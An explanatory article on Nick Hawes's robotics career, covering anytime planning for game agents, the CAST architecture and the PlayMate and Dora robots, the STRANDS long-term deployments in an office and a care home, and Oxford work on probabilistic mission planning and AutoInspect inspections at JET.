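# Nick Hawes: career and research from Birmingham to the Oxford Robotics Institute

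## Early career: planning for game characters and architectures for robots, 1999–2012

Nick Hawes is Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the University of Oxford, where he has directed the Oxford Robotics Institute since 2022. He earned his degrees at the University of Birmingham and, apart from a short spell in Dublin, worked there until he moved to Oxford in 2017. He first researched software for computer-game characters, then turned to robots that have to see, talk, plan and move. From 2013 to 2017 he coordinated STRANDS, a European project that put mobile robots into workplaces for months at a time. His Oxford group studies how robots should decide what to do when the outcomes of their actions are uncertain.

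A planner is a program that works out which actions will take an agent, such as a robot or a game character, from its present situation to a goal. The simplest planners assume that every action has its intended effect. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model that allows for uncertain outcomes. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability of each outcome of each action, and the resulting costs or rewards. Solving an MDP yields a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each state, so the agent still has an action to take after an unlucky outcome. An architecture divides a robot's software into parts such as vision, language, planning and movement, and determines how those parts share information.

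Hawes received a BSc in artificial intelligence in 1999 and a PhD in 2004, both from Birmingham, according to his University of Oxford staff profile, *Nick Hawes*. The profile then lists postdoctoral posts at MIT's Media Lab Europe in Dublin and at Birmingham's School of Computer Science, where he led a research group on AI for robots from 2009. Champions Speakers, an agency that books him for talks, dates the Dublin post to 2003, his return to Birmingham as a research fellow to 2004, and a lectureship in intelligent robotics to 2009.

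The agency also lists him as a "PhD Student at Sony Computer Entertainment Europe" from 1999, but his doctorate was from Birmingham, and Sony paid for at least part of it. The university's catalogue entry for his thesis, *Anytime deliberation for computer game agents* (Hawes, 2004), names Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at Birmingham, as supervisor. The entry has "None/not applicable" under "Funders", apparently because nobody filled in the field. In the acknowledgements of the thesis, whose title page is dated November 2003, Hawes (2003) thanks Sony for its "support and funding". He also credits an external supervisor, Ian Wright, with perhaps the greatest influence on the day-to-day direction of the work.

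### A planner that can stop at any moment

Characters in computer games have very little time to plan, because the game world keeps changing while they do so and most of the processor's time goes to graphics and the player's input. Hawes put the share available for AI at around 10%. In an early conference paper, Hawes (2000) proposed building such a character on CogAff, Sloman's general scheme for agent architectures, and discussed anytime algorithms as a way for it to plan. An anytime algorithm can give an answer whenever it is stopped, and the answer improves the longer the algorithm runs. *Anytime planning for agent behaviour* (Hawes, 2001) presented a working planner of this kind, A-UMCP (Anytime-UMCP), which Hawes made by modifying the existing planner UMCP.

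Most planners work in discrete cycles, so stopping one is easy, but getting a usable plan from it is harder. If a planner that searches forward from the present situation is interrupted, it holds a sequence of actions that may not bring the character any closer to the goal. A planner that searches backward from the goal holds the end of a plan, which may start from a situation the character can't reach. Hawes therefore chose hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, which breaks an abstract task into smaller tasks until only executable actions remain. After every cycle, an HTN planner holds a plan that runs from start to finish, though some of its steps may still be abstract. A character that can carry out abstract steps can begin acting on that plan at once.

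This condition also determines what counts as a good plan. The character must interpret any abstract step for itself, using stock reactions or a lookup of the actions that could make up the step. The more abstract the step, the more likely the character is to get it wrong or do it inefficiently. Hawes therefore measured a plan's quality by its abstractness rather than by the more usual number of steps or use of resources, which are poor indicators of whether a half-finished plan will work when executed.

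The natural way to measure the abstractness of a step is to count how many refinements separate it from executable actions. One might hope to do this once, in advance, and store the answers in a table. The blocks world, a standard test problem in which an agent stacks and unstacks blocks on a table, shows why that fails. Take the task Clear(A), which means "make sure nothing sits on block A":

- If nothing sits on A, the task needs no action, and its cost is 0.
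- If block B sits on A, the planner must replace Clear(A) with Clear(B), which already holds, followed by unstacking B from A. The cost is 1.
- If B sits on A and C sits on B, the planner must first clear B by unstacking C, and only then unstack B. The cost is 2.

The same task therefore needs a different amount of processing in each situation, and the planner has to estimate that amount while it runs. Hawes borrowed a method from the Heuristic Search Planner of Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner. Each action in a planning problem adds some facts to the description of the world and deletes others. For example, unstacking C from B adds "B is clear" and deletes "C is on B". The method ignores the deletions. Starting from the current facts, it applies every applicable action at once, adds all the new facts, and repeats until the desired fact appears. The estimate is the number of rounds this takes.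 In the three-block case, "B is clear" appears in round one and "A is clear" in round two. Because facts only accumulate, the calculation doesn't have to account for one action undoing another, which makes it much easier than full planning but also less accurate. When Hawes compared the estimates with actual processor time on sample problems, they separated more abstract tasks from less abstract ones, but tasks with the same estimate could take different amounts of time.

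The cost of a whole plan is the sum of the costs of its steps. A-UMCP keeps its partial plans in a list and works on the most promising one, scoring each with the standard search formula *g* + *wh*, where *g* is the cost accumulated so far, *h* is the estimated cost of making the plan fully executable, and *w* is a weight that Hawes set to 4. This high weight makes the search greedy, so it tends to pursue one branch until that branch succeeds or fails. The estimate also lets A-UMCP discard some options early. UMCP allows a step such as Clear(A) to become "do nothing" if A is already clear, but the original planner had to pursue that option some way before discovering that it did not apply. In A-UMCP, any cost above 0 shows immediately that the fact does not yet hold.

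An HTN planner cannot always detect that a branch is a dead end until it has refined the plan quite far, and when it backtracks it may have to resume from a more abstract plan than the one it has just abandoned. If interrupted at that point, it would return a worse plan than it would have a moment earlier, which an anytime algorithm must not allow. Hawes solved this by storing the least abstract plan found so far and returning that one, so that plan quality, as he defined it, can never fall.

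But this guarantee covers only how abstract the plan is. The stored plan may come from a branch that the planner has since rejected as unworkable. Hawes accepted this because such a plan is at least easier to execute than the alternatives. That choice is defensible for a game character, since he wanted believable behaviour and said that optimal plans did not interest him, but it would be much harder to defend for a machine that can damage things.

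In tests on blocks problems and a small shopping problem, most of the fall in cost came within roughly the first third of the planning cycles, which suits an algorithm that may be interrupted. Compared with a version without the estimate, A-UMCP spent up to about 60% more of its effort on the branch that led to a solution, and at worst did no better. In 2001 only the planner was finished. Hawes was still building the character that would use it, and he said that the question of how to execute abstract steps had the least satisfactory answers.

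Hawes's thesis describes a game character, an agent that plays capture-the-flag in the commercial shooting game *Unreal Tournament*. He developed the agent in four stages: a basic version, one that could interrupt its actions, one that could interrupt its planner, and one that used anytime planning in full. He then studied its behaviour when scoring under pressure, when intercepting an enemy and over a full game. Hawes reported that its behaviour varied intelligently as the pressure on it rose, and he called it a proof of concept. By then, half of the thesis's contribution was the architecture around the planner, and he worked on architectures next.

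### CoSy: shared memories and a robot at a table

Back in Birmingham, Hawes joined CoSy, a four-year European project on robots that work alongside people. His closest collaborators there were Sloman and Jeremy Wyatt, of the university's Intelligent Robotics Lab. The partners included the German research centre DFKI in Saarbrücken and the universities of Freiburg, Ljubljana and Darmstadt. Each group brought software for its own speciality, and all of it had to work together in one robot. Researchers usually designed each robot's architecture from scratch. Hawes, Wyatt and colleagues argued in *Architecture and Representations* that nobody could learn much about architectures this way, because two robots with different architectures usually differ in their tasks, surroundings and algorithms as well.

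Their answer was a family of architectures, the CoSy Architecture Schema, and a software toolkit, CAST, for building members of that family. In CAST, a component writes its results to a shared working memory, where other components can read and improve the same entry, whereas in many robot toolkits it sends them directly to the components that need them. When somebody puts an object on the table, for example, one vision component creates an entry for it, another adds its colour, and another its shape, all in parallel. Components subscribe to the kinds of change that concern them and wait until one occurs.

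A large robot has several of these memories, each serving a group of related components called a sub-architecture. By default a component can read from any memory but write only to that of its own sub-architecture. The team adopted this division after early systems in which every change triggered a check for every component, leaving the robot, in their word, "paralysed".

Because the memories are divided, the robot must work out which entries refer to the same object, a task that the team called binding. If a person says "the blue thing", for example, the language memory holds an entry for something blue, and the vision memory may hold entries for several blue objects. CAST robots translate everything into one common format, which takes at most 2*N* translators for *N* sub-architectures, or 14 for a robot with seven. Translating directly between every pair would take *N*(*N* − 1), or 42.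 A separate binding component compares the translated entries by features such as colour and position, rejects any pairing with a mismatch, and joins the entries with the most matches. When two candidates tie, it can pick one at random or get help from another part of the system.

The team tried all this on the PlayMate, a robot with an arm and cameras at a table. In *Towards an Integrated Robot with Multiple Cognitive Functions*, Hawes, Sloman and colleagues (2007) traced one session event by event. A tutor put down a red object and told the robot that it was red, then swapped it for a blue one. The robot had learned only one colour, so it asked whether the new object was red, and the tutor corrected it. The tutor then placed a red object between two blue ones and told the robot to put the blue things to the left of the red thing. The robot moved only the blue object on the right. To do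 this, it had to match the plural phrase "the blue things" to two objects it could see, use colour words it had learned minutes before, and turn "left of" into a position on the table.

By the end of the project the PlayMate had seven sub-architectures and could ask which of two objects a person meant. *The PlayMate System*, by Hawes, Wyatt and colleagues, describes what they had simplified. The vision software assumed that no object hid another. Every object had a handle or a shape that a two-fingered gripper could easily hold, and the team used standard grasping methods because they were interested in how the system's parts fitted together.

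CAST also let Hawes and colleagues experiment on the architecture itself. They rearranged part of the PlayMate's software without changing the components' code. One design put all the components on a single memory. A grouped design kept the original division by function, and an isolated design gave each component its own memory to approximate direct messaging. The team built each design with and without spatial reasoning, which made six systems. They ran each system on simulated scenes of one, two and three objects, twenty times for each scene size, for a total of 360 runs.

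The grouped design performed best. On average, the single-memory design needed about 2,000 more communication events per run to do the same job, and the isolated design needed about 4,000 more than the single-memory design. With a single memory, every component had to filter notifications of every change in the system. In the isolated design, the memories did this filtering instead, but each piece of information had to travel further. The pattern held for all three scenes, with or without spatial reasoning.

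The team counted internal traffic rather than success at tasks because the cut-down system could do too little for its behaviour to be informative. The isolated design still ran inside CAST, where components communicate only through memories, so part of its overhead may come from the toolkit. The experiment is good evidence for grouping components by function in a CAST robot, but weaker evidence against toolkits designed for direct messages from the start. Still, it varied only the architecture, which most comparisons of robots at the time did not do.

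The same chapter describes an early use at Birmingham of the probabilistic models that later became central to Hawes's work, though Mohan Sridharan, Wyatt and Richard Dearden developed the method. They used a partially observable MDP to choose which vision routines the PlayMate should run to answer a query such as "Where is the blue circle?", given that each routine takes time and sometimes makes mistakes. In this type of MDP, the agent cannot see the true state and instead maintains probabilities over the possible states. The policy might run the colour routine on one region of the image, move on to the next region if the result is red, and run the unreliable shape routine twice before answering.

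Such models grow quickly with the number of image regions. With five possible colour labels and five shape labels, one region has 25 combinations, two have 625 and three have 15,625. Solving the full model for two regions took days, so the researchers solved a small model for each region and used another model to choose among regions. In tests on the robot, this approach classified correctly 91.67% of the time, compared with 76.67% both for running every routine on every region and for a planner that did not represent uncertainty. It took somewhat longer to execute than that planner because the robot sometimes looked twice.

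### CogX: a robot that keeps track of what it does not know

CogX, which ran from 2008 to 2012, extended planning for information from single images to whole buildings. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists a Birmingham address for the coordinator and describes the aim as robots that model their own knowledge, notice the gaps in it and choose which to fill. *Self-Understanding & Self-Extension*, by Wyatt, Aydemir and colleagues, describes two such robots. George learned about objects by questioning a person, and Dora, a wheeled robot, explored offices. Three of the paper's fifteen authors, Wyatt, Marc Hanheide and Hawes, worked at Birmingham, and the others came from KTH in Stockholm, DFKI, Freiburg, Ljubljana and the Vienna University of Technology. Hawes's most clearly traceable contribution is the architecture from CoSy, which both robots used and which had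 separate memories for vision, space and so on.

Dora's map was a network of places grouped into rooms, and it had two kinds of gap. The first was unexplored space. The software added a "placeholder" wherever the robot could probably go but had not yet been, and this provisional place later became a real one or disappeared. The second was a room of unknown type. Dora classified rooms by the objects in them. A kitchen, for instance, was a room containing at least two typical kitchen objects. A room's type stayed blank until the robot had found enough objects.

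To work on such gaps, a planner needs a way to represent knowledge that the robot will have in future. It can predict that a search for objects will reveal a room's type, even though it cannot predict whether the room will turn out to be an office or a kitchen. Dora's planning language therefore paired a fact with a second variable that recorded only whether the robot knew the fact, and an action such as "categorise this room" changed the second variable. The designers could then set a goal like "know the type of every room and explore every place", and the planner revised its plan whenever the robot discovered another room.

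Dora usually had more gaps than it could deal with at once, so it chose among them in stages. Simple processes monitored the map and created a goal for each gap. A fast, crude filter could then hold some goals back, leaving fewer for slower processes to evaluate. These weighed the information each goal was expected to yield against the planner's estimate of the effort needed to achieve it. For a placeholder, the expected gain depended on the amount of open floor visible in that direction and the length of the border with unknown space. For a room, it increased with the room's size. The general design also allowed for urgency, but the team left it out of Dora because they had given none of its drives priority.

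In a typical run, Dora began with an empty map, or a partial one from a short guided tour, and then alternated between exploring and searching rooms for objects. In one example it found two bookshelves and concluded that it was in an office. A library would presumably have passed the same test, so the inference could have been wrong. Dora could recognise gaps in its knowledge only if its designers had anticipated them. For example, it had a fixed list of room types and could not represent the possibility that a room was of a new type.

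Laboratory runs like these can show that a design works, which is significant when a robot combines software from six institutions. They can also expose faults, such as the one that paralysed the early PlayMate, and with a toolkit like CAST they allow controlled comparisons. But they are short, and the people who built the robot are usually there to choose the objects and restart whatever crashes. An hour-long run reveals almost nothing about faults that occur once a week, or about whether a map is still useful after the furniture has been rearranged. Wyatt and colleagues added simulations to get more data, but a simulation includes only the difficulties that somebody thought to put in it.

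The University of Birmingham announced in *Birmingham's Household Robot Visits the Big City* (2011) that Dora would appear at the Science Museum in London from 1 to 4 December 2011. In 2013, Hawes took on a much harder problem with STRANDS, which was to get robots to do useful work for months without an expert nearby.

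## The STRANDS project: robots in an office and a care home, 2013–2017

STRANDS aimed for long-term autonomy, meaning robots that could run for weeks or more without expert help. Many mobile robots of the time couldn't run for more than a few hours among people. According to the project description on CORDIS, this was because their software treated a moved chair or a passing person as a faulty reading, and the resulting errors built up. The STRANDS team proposed that robots should instead learn how their surroundings changed. This should let them run for longer, which would give them more to learn from. The team planned to have robots running for at least 120 days by the end of the project.

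Hawes was a Senior Lecturer in Intelligent Robotics when the project began, according to the University of Birmingham's *Robots that learn from experience*, and he later became a Reader, the rank below professor. He coordinated the eight partners and led the research on how a robot could use the patterns it found. Six were universities: Birmingham, Lincoln, Leeds, KTH in Stockholm, RWTH Aachen and the Vienna University of Technology. The security company G4S provided an office in Tewkesbury, England, and an Austrian institute for research on ageing provided access to Haus der Barmherzigkeit, a large care home in Vienna.

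The university put the project at £7.2 million. *STRANDS*, a republished copy of the EU's project data, gives a total cost of €10,774,552 and an EU contribution of €8,234,543 for 1 April 2013 to 31 May 2017. At 2013 exchange rates, £7.2 million is close to the EU's contribution, so the university's figure apparently leaves out about €2.5 million that came from elsewhere.

The University of Birmingham's thesis catalogue lists eight doctoral theses under Hawes's supervision. Three of the students co-wrote the main article on STRANDS. Jay Young's thesis (2016) was on learning by observation, Lenka Mudrová's (2017) on scheduling a robot's tasks, and Ferdian Jovan's (2019) on the statistics of periodic events that a robot can only partly observe. Fatma Faruq, who finished a thesis on multi-robot planning in 2022, co-wrote a later paper on the planning method the robots used.

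### How the robots kept running

The team used the SCITOS A5, a wheeled robot from the German firm MetraLabs that cost about €30,000, according to a 2014 Quartz report. It could run for 12 hours on one charge and dock itself to recharge.

Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues described the software in *The STRANDS Project* (2017). For each deployment, the team used the robot's laser scanner to make a fixed map of the building. Although the project was about change, a fixed map was enough for the robot to work out where it was, because walls don't move. Whenever the robot docked, it also reset its estimated position to the charger's known location, so errors could build up only between charges.

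The team drew a network of linked places on top of this map. A place might be one side of a door, or a spot with a good view of a desk. Each link specified whether the robot should drive normally, use a special routine for doors or dock. The robot planned its journeys along these links, which kept it mostly on ground the team knew it could cross.

Everything the robot did was a task with a place, a maximum duration and a time window. A scheduler ordered the tasks so that each fell within its window and the robot had time to travel between them. Charging and database backups were scheduled as tasks too. If a task failed or overran, the software stopped or restarted it so that it didn't delay later tasks. The software also restarted components that crashed or whose output slowed enough to suggest a fault. Most subsystems ran only when a task needed them, which saved power and gave bugs fewer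 chances to appear.

Navigation failures were a bigger threat, because a robot stuck behind a chair can't get back to its charger. When the robot failed to travel along a link, it worked through a list of remedies. It might clear its record of temporary obstacles, in case the person in its way had gone, or turn its head camera backwards and reverse along the path it had taken. It could also ask people nearby for help, on its screen and aloud. If something pressed its bumper, a safety switch cut the motors, and somebody had to push the robot clear.

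### Learning which routes to trust

To avoid needing those remedies, the robot logged every journey along a link, recording whether it succeeded and how long it took. The software used this log to build an MDP of the building. The states were the places, plus one state for failure, and the actions were the links. The software used past successes and failures to estimate the probability that an attempt would reach the next place, and past durations to estimate how long it would take.

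A corridor may be clear at ten and crowded at noon, a difference that a plain average would hide. A method called FreMEn (Frequency Map Enhancement) was therefore used to find repeating patterns in the log, such as daily or weekly ones, and to predict each link's probability of success and travel time for the hour when the robot would set out. Solving the MDP for a given destination then produced a policy that favoured quick and reliable links.

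An invented example shows why the quickest route may not be the best. Route A takes 30 seconds and succeeds 60% of the time. Route B takes 50 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. Each failure costs another 60 seconds, after which, to keep the sum simple, the robot arrives anyway. The expected times are:

- Route A: 30 + 0.40 × 60 = 54 seconds
- Route B: 50 + 0.05 × 60 = 53 seconds

The slower route has an expected time one second shorter. Route A would be better if a failure delayed the robot by less than about 57 seconds. The choice also depends on the time of day. If route A succeeded 80% of the time in the evening, its expected time would drop to 42 seconds and the robot should switch to it.

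In practice, some failures leave the robot stranded, and it is hard to express how bad that is as a time penalty. The planner in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) therefore puts the probability of finishing the task first. It compares expected times only between options that are equal in that probability and in how much of the task they are likely to complete. Under that rule, the planner would choose route B however small the time penalty for failure was. It also accepts goals written in temporal logic.

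The probabilities reflect the people in a building as much as its layout. Marc Hanheide of the University of Lincoln wrote a 2015 paper with Hawes and others, and his slides, *Adaptive Long-Term Autonomy*, reproduce part of it. They calculated that a robot was more likely to complete a journey when the office was probably occupied. People no doubt got in its way, but a stuck robot could ask them for help, which the researchers didn't count as a failure.

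### Four deployments and two measures

The team measured the robots' endurance in two ways. Total system lifetime (TSL) is the time a robot stays available before an unrecoverable failure or an unrequested expert intervention. Autonomy percentage is the share of its permitted operating time that it spends performing tasks. The team needed the second measure because a robot that does nothing can easily achieve a long lifetime. Hawes and colleagues acknowledged that neither measure shows how well a robot did its work.

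The project's first office robot, Bob, began a three-week trial at G4S in 2014, checking that doors were closed and desks were clear. The University of Birmingham's *G4S takes on a new recruit* called this the first time an autonomous robot had done "a real job" in a working office. That claim is doubtful, because the CoBots, four service robots at Carnegie Mellon University, had together travelled more than 1,000 km by November 2014. A similar robot to Bob worked in the Vienna care home, and both sites hosted longer deployments in 2015.

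| Deployment | Distance | Tasks | Runs | Longest run | Total of all runs | Autonomy percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home, 2014 | 27.94 km | 1,985 | 18 | 7 days 3 h | 20 days 19 h | 38.80% |
| Office, 2014 | 20.64 km | 963 | 18 | 6 days 19 h | 21 days 0 h | 18.27% |
| Care home, 2015 | 23.41 km | 865 | 5 | 15 days 6 h | 27 days 8 h | 53.51% |
| Office, 2015 | 44.25 km | 4,631 | 2 | 28 days 0 h | 35 days 3 h | 51.10% |

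Together the robots completed 8,444 tasks and covered 116 km in 43 runs, with a combined lifetime of 104 days 7 hours (2,503 hours). The article also gives the total as 2,545 hours, but its average of 58 hours 12 minutes per run matches the first figure, so 2,545 is probably a mistake.

A system's lifetime in days is good evidence that it survived but little evidence of how much work it did, because the clock kept running at night and on days off. By Hanheide's figures, the robot at the care home in 2015 spent 135 of its 253 permitted working hours on tasks. Five of the 15 days in its longest run were days off.

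Even so, Hawes and colleagues believed the 28-day run was the longest continuous one by any indoor service robot that could do several kinds of task. The CoBots had covered far more ground, but in 3,199 runs that averaged 23 minutes, and they couldn't recharge themselves. A robot programmed by the American company Willow Garage had earlier run for 13 days in an office, with a person able to take remote control when it got into difficulty.

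The target for 2014 was a run of 15 days, and the longest lasted seven. Most failures that year were crashes and deadlocks in the team's own software. Hawes told Quartz that the robot at Birmingham had "required more human expert input than we wanted". The target for 2015 was 30 days, and the office robot came within two days of it before its motors stopped responding to commands, a fault that a firmware update later fixed. Of the seven runs in 2015, two ended because of bugs in the team's software, one because a decorator switched the robot off, and four because of faults in other software or hardware. Sources of such faults, according to the team, included USB drivers, power cables and the network.

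The trials involved a decorator, who would probably not have been part of a laboratory trial. Running trials over two years also let the team check whether its repairs worked. In the office, 18 runs in 2014 totalled 21 days, while two runs in 2015 totalled 35 days.

The robots often had to recover from navigation failures. In the 2015 deployments they made 2,288 recovery attempts, of which 900 (39%) succeeded, meaning that no new failure followed within a minute or a metre of travel. Asking for a push after a bumper press worked 177 times out of 325. The remedies for a blocked or missing path worked 707 times out of 1,700, and driving the motors harder when the robot was stuck on carpet worked 16 times out of 263. One incident could produce several failed attempts before a successful one, and any incident left unresolved could have ended the run. The robots managed without experts, but many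 of the recoveries depended on help from passing office workers.

The project's targets for the third year were a lifetime of 60 days and an autonomy percentage of 30%. From March to May 2016, Henry, the robot in the care home, worked with no developers on site. It covered about 50 km and completed 1,890 tasks. Its autonomy percentage of 39.53% beat the target, but its longest run, 25 days 11 hours including eight days off, fell short of the 60 days.

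Another robot, Betty, went to the Transport Systems Catapult, a transport technology centre in Milton Keynes, in 2016. "We expect her to operate for two months without expert input," Hawes said in the University of Birmingham's *Betty, the autonomous robot, starts work as trainee office manager*. The published results for these later deployments are mostly combined totals. Lacerda and colleagues report a total of more than eight months for the project's later years, and the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mission Planning for Mobile Robots with Probabilistic Guarantees* reports more than a year across several deployments. Because these totals combine separate runs, they can't show that any robot met the 120-day target. The longest single run in any of these accounts is still the 28 days of 2015.

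### What the robots learned from long runs

Long runs were supposed to make the robots better at their jobs. The office robot recorded 42,850 walking paths in 2015. Each night its software grouped a selection of the day's paths by how people had moved in relation to landmarks such as desks. During the day, when someone took a path unlike any of the groups, the robot went to ask them to confirm their identity with a card reader.

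To catch somebody in time, the robot had to match a path to a group after seeing only the start of it. The team tested this using the first 20% of each path from a later week. The software's F1 score was 0.29 after training on one week of data (342 paths) and 0.53 after training on five weeks (1,016 paths). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (how often the software was right when it assigned a path to a group) with recall (what share of a group's paths it recognised).

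That is a real improvement, but the score is still modest. Recall doubled from 0.24 to 0.48, while precision fell from 0.72 to 0.63. The number of groups also grew from 9 to 14, so the first and last scores come from slightly different tasks. The test measured recognition of ordinary movement. Hawes and colleagues didn't report how many alerts the robot raised or how many were justified, which a security firm would presumably want to know first.

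In Vienna the robot served as an information terminal, showing the menu, news and other items on its touchscreen. It used FreMEn to predict where and when people would use it, and divided its visits between promising places and places where it had too little data. The number of successful interactions per day rose over the 2015 deployment, but the team had no control group, so the rise may have come from people getting used to the robot or learning where to find it.

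In the 2016 deployment, the success rate rose again, and the trend was statistically significant, but as before, the rise could have come from growing familiarity rather than better scheduling. The scheduling also ignored travel time, so the robot sometimes spent longer driving between places than offering information. Later simulations suggested that a better scheduling method could more than double the number of potential interactions. Of the 2,513 screens people requested on the terminal, 1,308 were photographs and 489 were the menu.

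### What the care home made of the robot

Denise Hebesberger, who studied the robot's reception in Vienna, told Quartz that people there were curious about it and open to it "as soon as they realized we don't want to replace any staff members". The study of that first deployment, *A Long-Term Autonomous Robot at a Care Hospital*, combined 12 hours of observation with ten interviews and 70 questionnaires among staff.

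In 2015 the robot also spent a month accompanying two weekly walking groups for residents with advanced dementia, playing music and showing pictures to entertain them. The findings, summarised in the STRANDS project's *Best HRI study paper at HRI 2016* (2016), suggested that a robot could improve the groups' motivation, mood and cohesion. But when it malfunctioned, it quickly became "a source of additional workload and exhaustion" for the therapists. A malfunction might have spoiled a walk even if the software logged a successful recovery a few minutes later.

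The therapists also found the robot "too autonomous", according to Hanheide, and wanted to be able to change plans on the spot and respond to their patients. Better reliability would not have fixed this problem, and neither TSL nor autonomy percentage could have revealed it, because a robot can score well on both while following a plan that its users would rather change. In the third year the team gave the therapists more control, and they said they would like to use the robot again.

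Hawes left Birmingham for Oxford in 2017 and, as the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Betty The Robot* records, took Betty with him.

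## The GOALS lab at Oxford: planning under uncertainty and field robots since 2017

In September 2017, Hawes moved to the Oxford Robotics Institute (ORI), a federation of research groups in the university's Department of Engineering Science. According to the University of Oxford, he joined as an Associate Professor and became a Tutorial Fellow of Pembroke College. He was Professor of AI and Robotics by May 2023, according to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 49* (2023).

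He leads the Goal-Oriented Long-Lived Systems (GOALS) lab at the ORI. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Goal Oriented Autonomous Long Lived Systems Research* describes three main lines of work. The first is planning for a single robot that has to run for days, weeks or months. The second is planning for groups, including robots that belong to different companies and people who share control with a robot. The third is planning with models that the robot learns as it goes, for example of radiation levels or ocean currents.

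Hawes began working with several of his collaborators at Birmingham. Bruno Lacerda and Lars Kunze worked on STRANDS there and then at the ORI, and Lacerda is now at Stateful Robotics, a company that grew out of the institute. Kunze and Hawes surveyed their field with colleagues from Lincoln in *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (Kunze, Hawes and colleagues, 2018). David Parker, who specialises in mathematically checking probabilistic systems, helped develop the lab's planning methods. Maurice Fallon, who runs the ORI's Dynamic Robot Systems group, supplies the mapping for the lab's inspection robots. The National Oceanography Centre in Southampton operates the underwater gliders.

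The lab's papers acknowledge several public funders. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) supported most of the work described below through the From Sensing to Collaboration programme. Innovate UK paid for the early development of AutoInspect, the lab's inspection system, with later funding from a fusion grant and the European Union's EUROfusion programme. The Natural Environment Research Council funded the glider research. The acknowledgements don't specify Hawes's role on each grant or how much of the money went to his lab.

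### Turning an instruction into a plan

The basic STRANDS navigation model finds the best way to a single destination, but many useful tasks also have an order or a condition. In 2014, Lacerda, Parker and Hawes published a method for such tasks that became central to the lab's work. The user states the task in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until".

Take the instruction "visit the valve, then the dock, and avoid the closed corridor until both are done". If *v*, *d* and *c* mean that the robot is at the valve, at the dock and in the corridor, the formula is:

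¬*c* U (*v* ∧ (¬*c* U *d*))

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". The robot must stay out of the corridor until it reaches the valve, and from then on must stay out of it until it reaches the dock. Software converts the formula into a small machine, called an automaton, that tracks progress:

- In stage 0, the robot has not yet visited the valve. Reaching the valve moves the machine to stage 1, while reaching the dock changes nothing.
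- In stage 1, the robot has visited the valve. Reaching the dock moves the machine to stage 2.
- In stage 2, the task is complete and the corridor no longer matters.
- Entering the corridor in stage 0 or 1 means permanent failure.

The planner then combines this machine with the MDP of the building by pairing every location with every stage. Ten locations and three stages give 30 combined states, plus one for failure. (Four of the 30 can't actually occur. A robot that reaches the valve in stage 0, for instance, is immediately in stage 1.)

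Without the stages, a policy could give only one action per location, so at a given junction the robot would always turn the same way. With them, it can turn towards the valve in stage 0 and towards the dock in stage 1. The stages also make the model larger. If the robot has to visit several places in any order, the machine needs a stage for each combination of places already visited, so each extra place doubles the number of stages. Five places need 32 stages and ten need 1,024.

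Once the two are combined, the planner can search for the policy most likely to complete the task. Suppose the robot has a 95% chance of getting from its starting point to the valve. From there, a short route to the dock succeeds 90% of the time and a longer one 98% of the time, and any failure ends the mission. The planner works backwards from the finished task. At the valve in stage 1, it chooses the longer route, which gives a 0.98 probability of completing the task. The probability from the start is therefore 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931.

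The method guarantees that, if the world behaves exactly as the model does, the robot will complete the task in about 93 of every 100 attempts, and no other policy will do better. This is a proof about the model, so its reliability in the real world depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are.

Small errors in those probabilities add up over a long mission. If a mission uses 20 links and each succeeds 99% of the time, the robot completes it 82% of the time, but only 54% if the true figure for each link is 97%. A robot would need a lot of experience to tell the two cases apart, because in 100 journeys along a link it would fail on average once in the first case and three times in the second. The model also assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the robot's present state. A worn motor or a crowded building can make failure more likely on many links at once, and the guarantee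 won't reflect this unless the model includes it.

The lab is still extending this work. Two papers from 2025 and 2026 listed in the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Publications @ GOALS* use signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or distance from an obstacle. Another 2025 paper, written with Parker, is about MDPs with several competing objectives.

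### AutoInspect at a fusion reactor

The lab's best-documented land robot used a simpler kind of planning. AutoInspect, software for robots that patrol industrial sites, combines mapping from Fallon's group with mission planning from Hawes's. It usually runs on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, which carries a 1.5 kg box with a laser scanner, three cameras, a motion sensor and a small computer.

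*AutoInspect* (Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team set up the system. An operator first drives the robot around the site to build a three-dimensional map. The software turns the robot's path into a network of places, and the operators remove redundant places and add inspection points and a charging dock. They then write missions, each a list of places and tasks to do there, and set a timetable. The team could usually start autonomous operation less than an hour after arriving.

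During a mission the robot takes the shortest path to the next place on its list. If something blocks a link, the software temporarily removes that link and finds another path. The STRANDS robots took into account the probability that each link would work, but this software doesn't. A longer article by Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, also called *AutoInspect*, lists planning with such probabilities as future work. The trials below are therefore evidence about the lab's mapping and engineering, but not about its temporal-logic planner.

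Both long trials took place at Culham in Oxfordshire, with the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA). In the summer of 2023, the robot patrolled a robotics test facility. From 21 February to 27 March 2024, it patrolled the hall of the Joint European Torus (JET). UKAEA's *Autonomous robot paves the way for future fusion maintenance* describes JET as one of the world's largest and most powerful fusion research machines until it stopped operating. The robot set out at 11:00 and 15:00, on weekdays at the test facility and every day at JET. At JET, it took ordinary and thermal images and measured gamma radiation.

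The team counted every human intervention. Minor ones, such as editing the map, were part of normal use. An intervention was serious if someone had to change or restart part of the running system, and fatal if they had to restart all the software or the hardware.

| | Test facility, 2023 | JET, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of trial | 49 days | 35 days |
| Missions | 84 | 81 |
| Successful inspection actions | 673 of 730 (92%) | 571 of 653 (87%) |
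| Distance walked | 13.6 km | 15 km |
| Time spent on missions | 13 h | 19 h 30 min |
| Serious or fatal interventions | 13 | 6 |
| Longest period without one | 14 days | 15 days |

The lower success rate at JET is partly misleading. Four of the eight missions that failed outright fell on a weekend when the team had disabled the robot's movement but left its timetable running. If failed actions were spread evenly across the eight missions, excluding those four would bring the rate back to about 92%.

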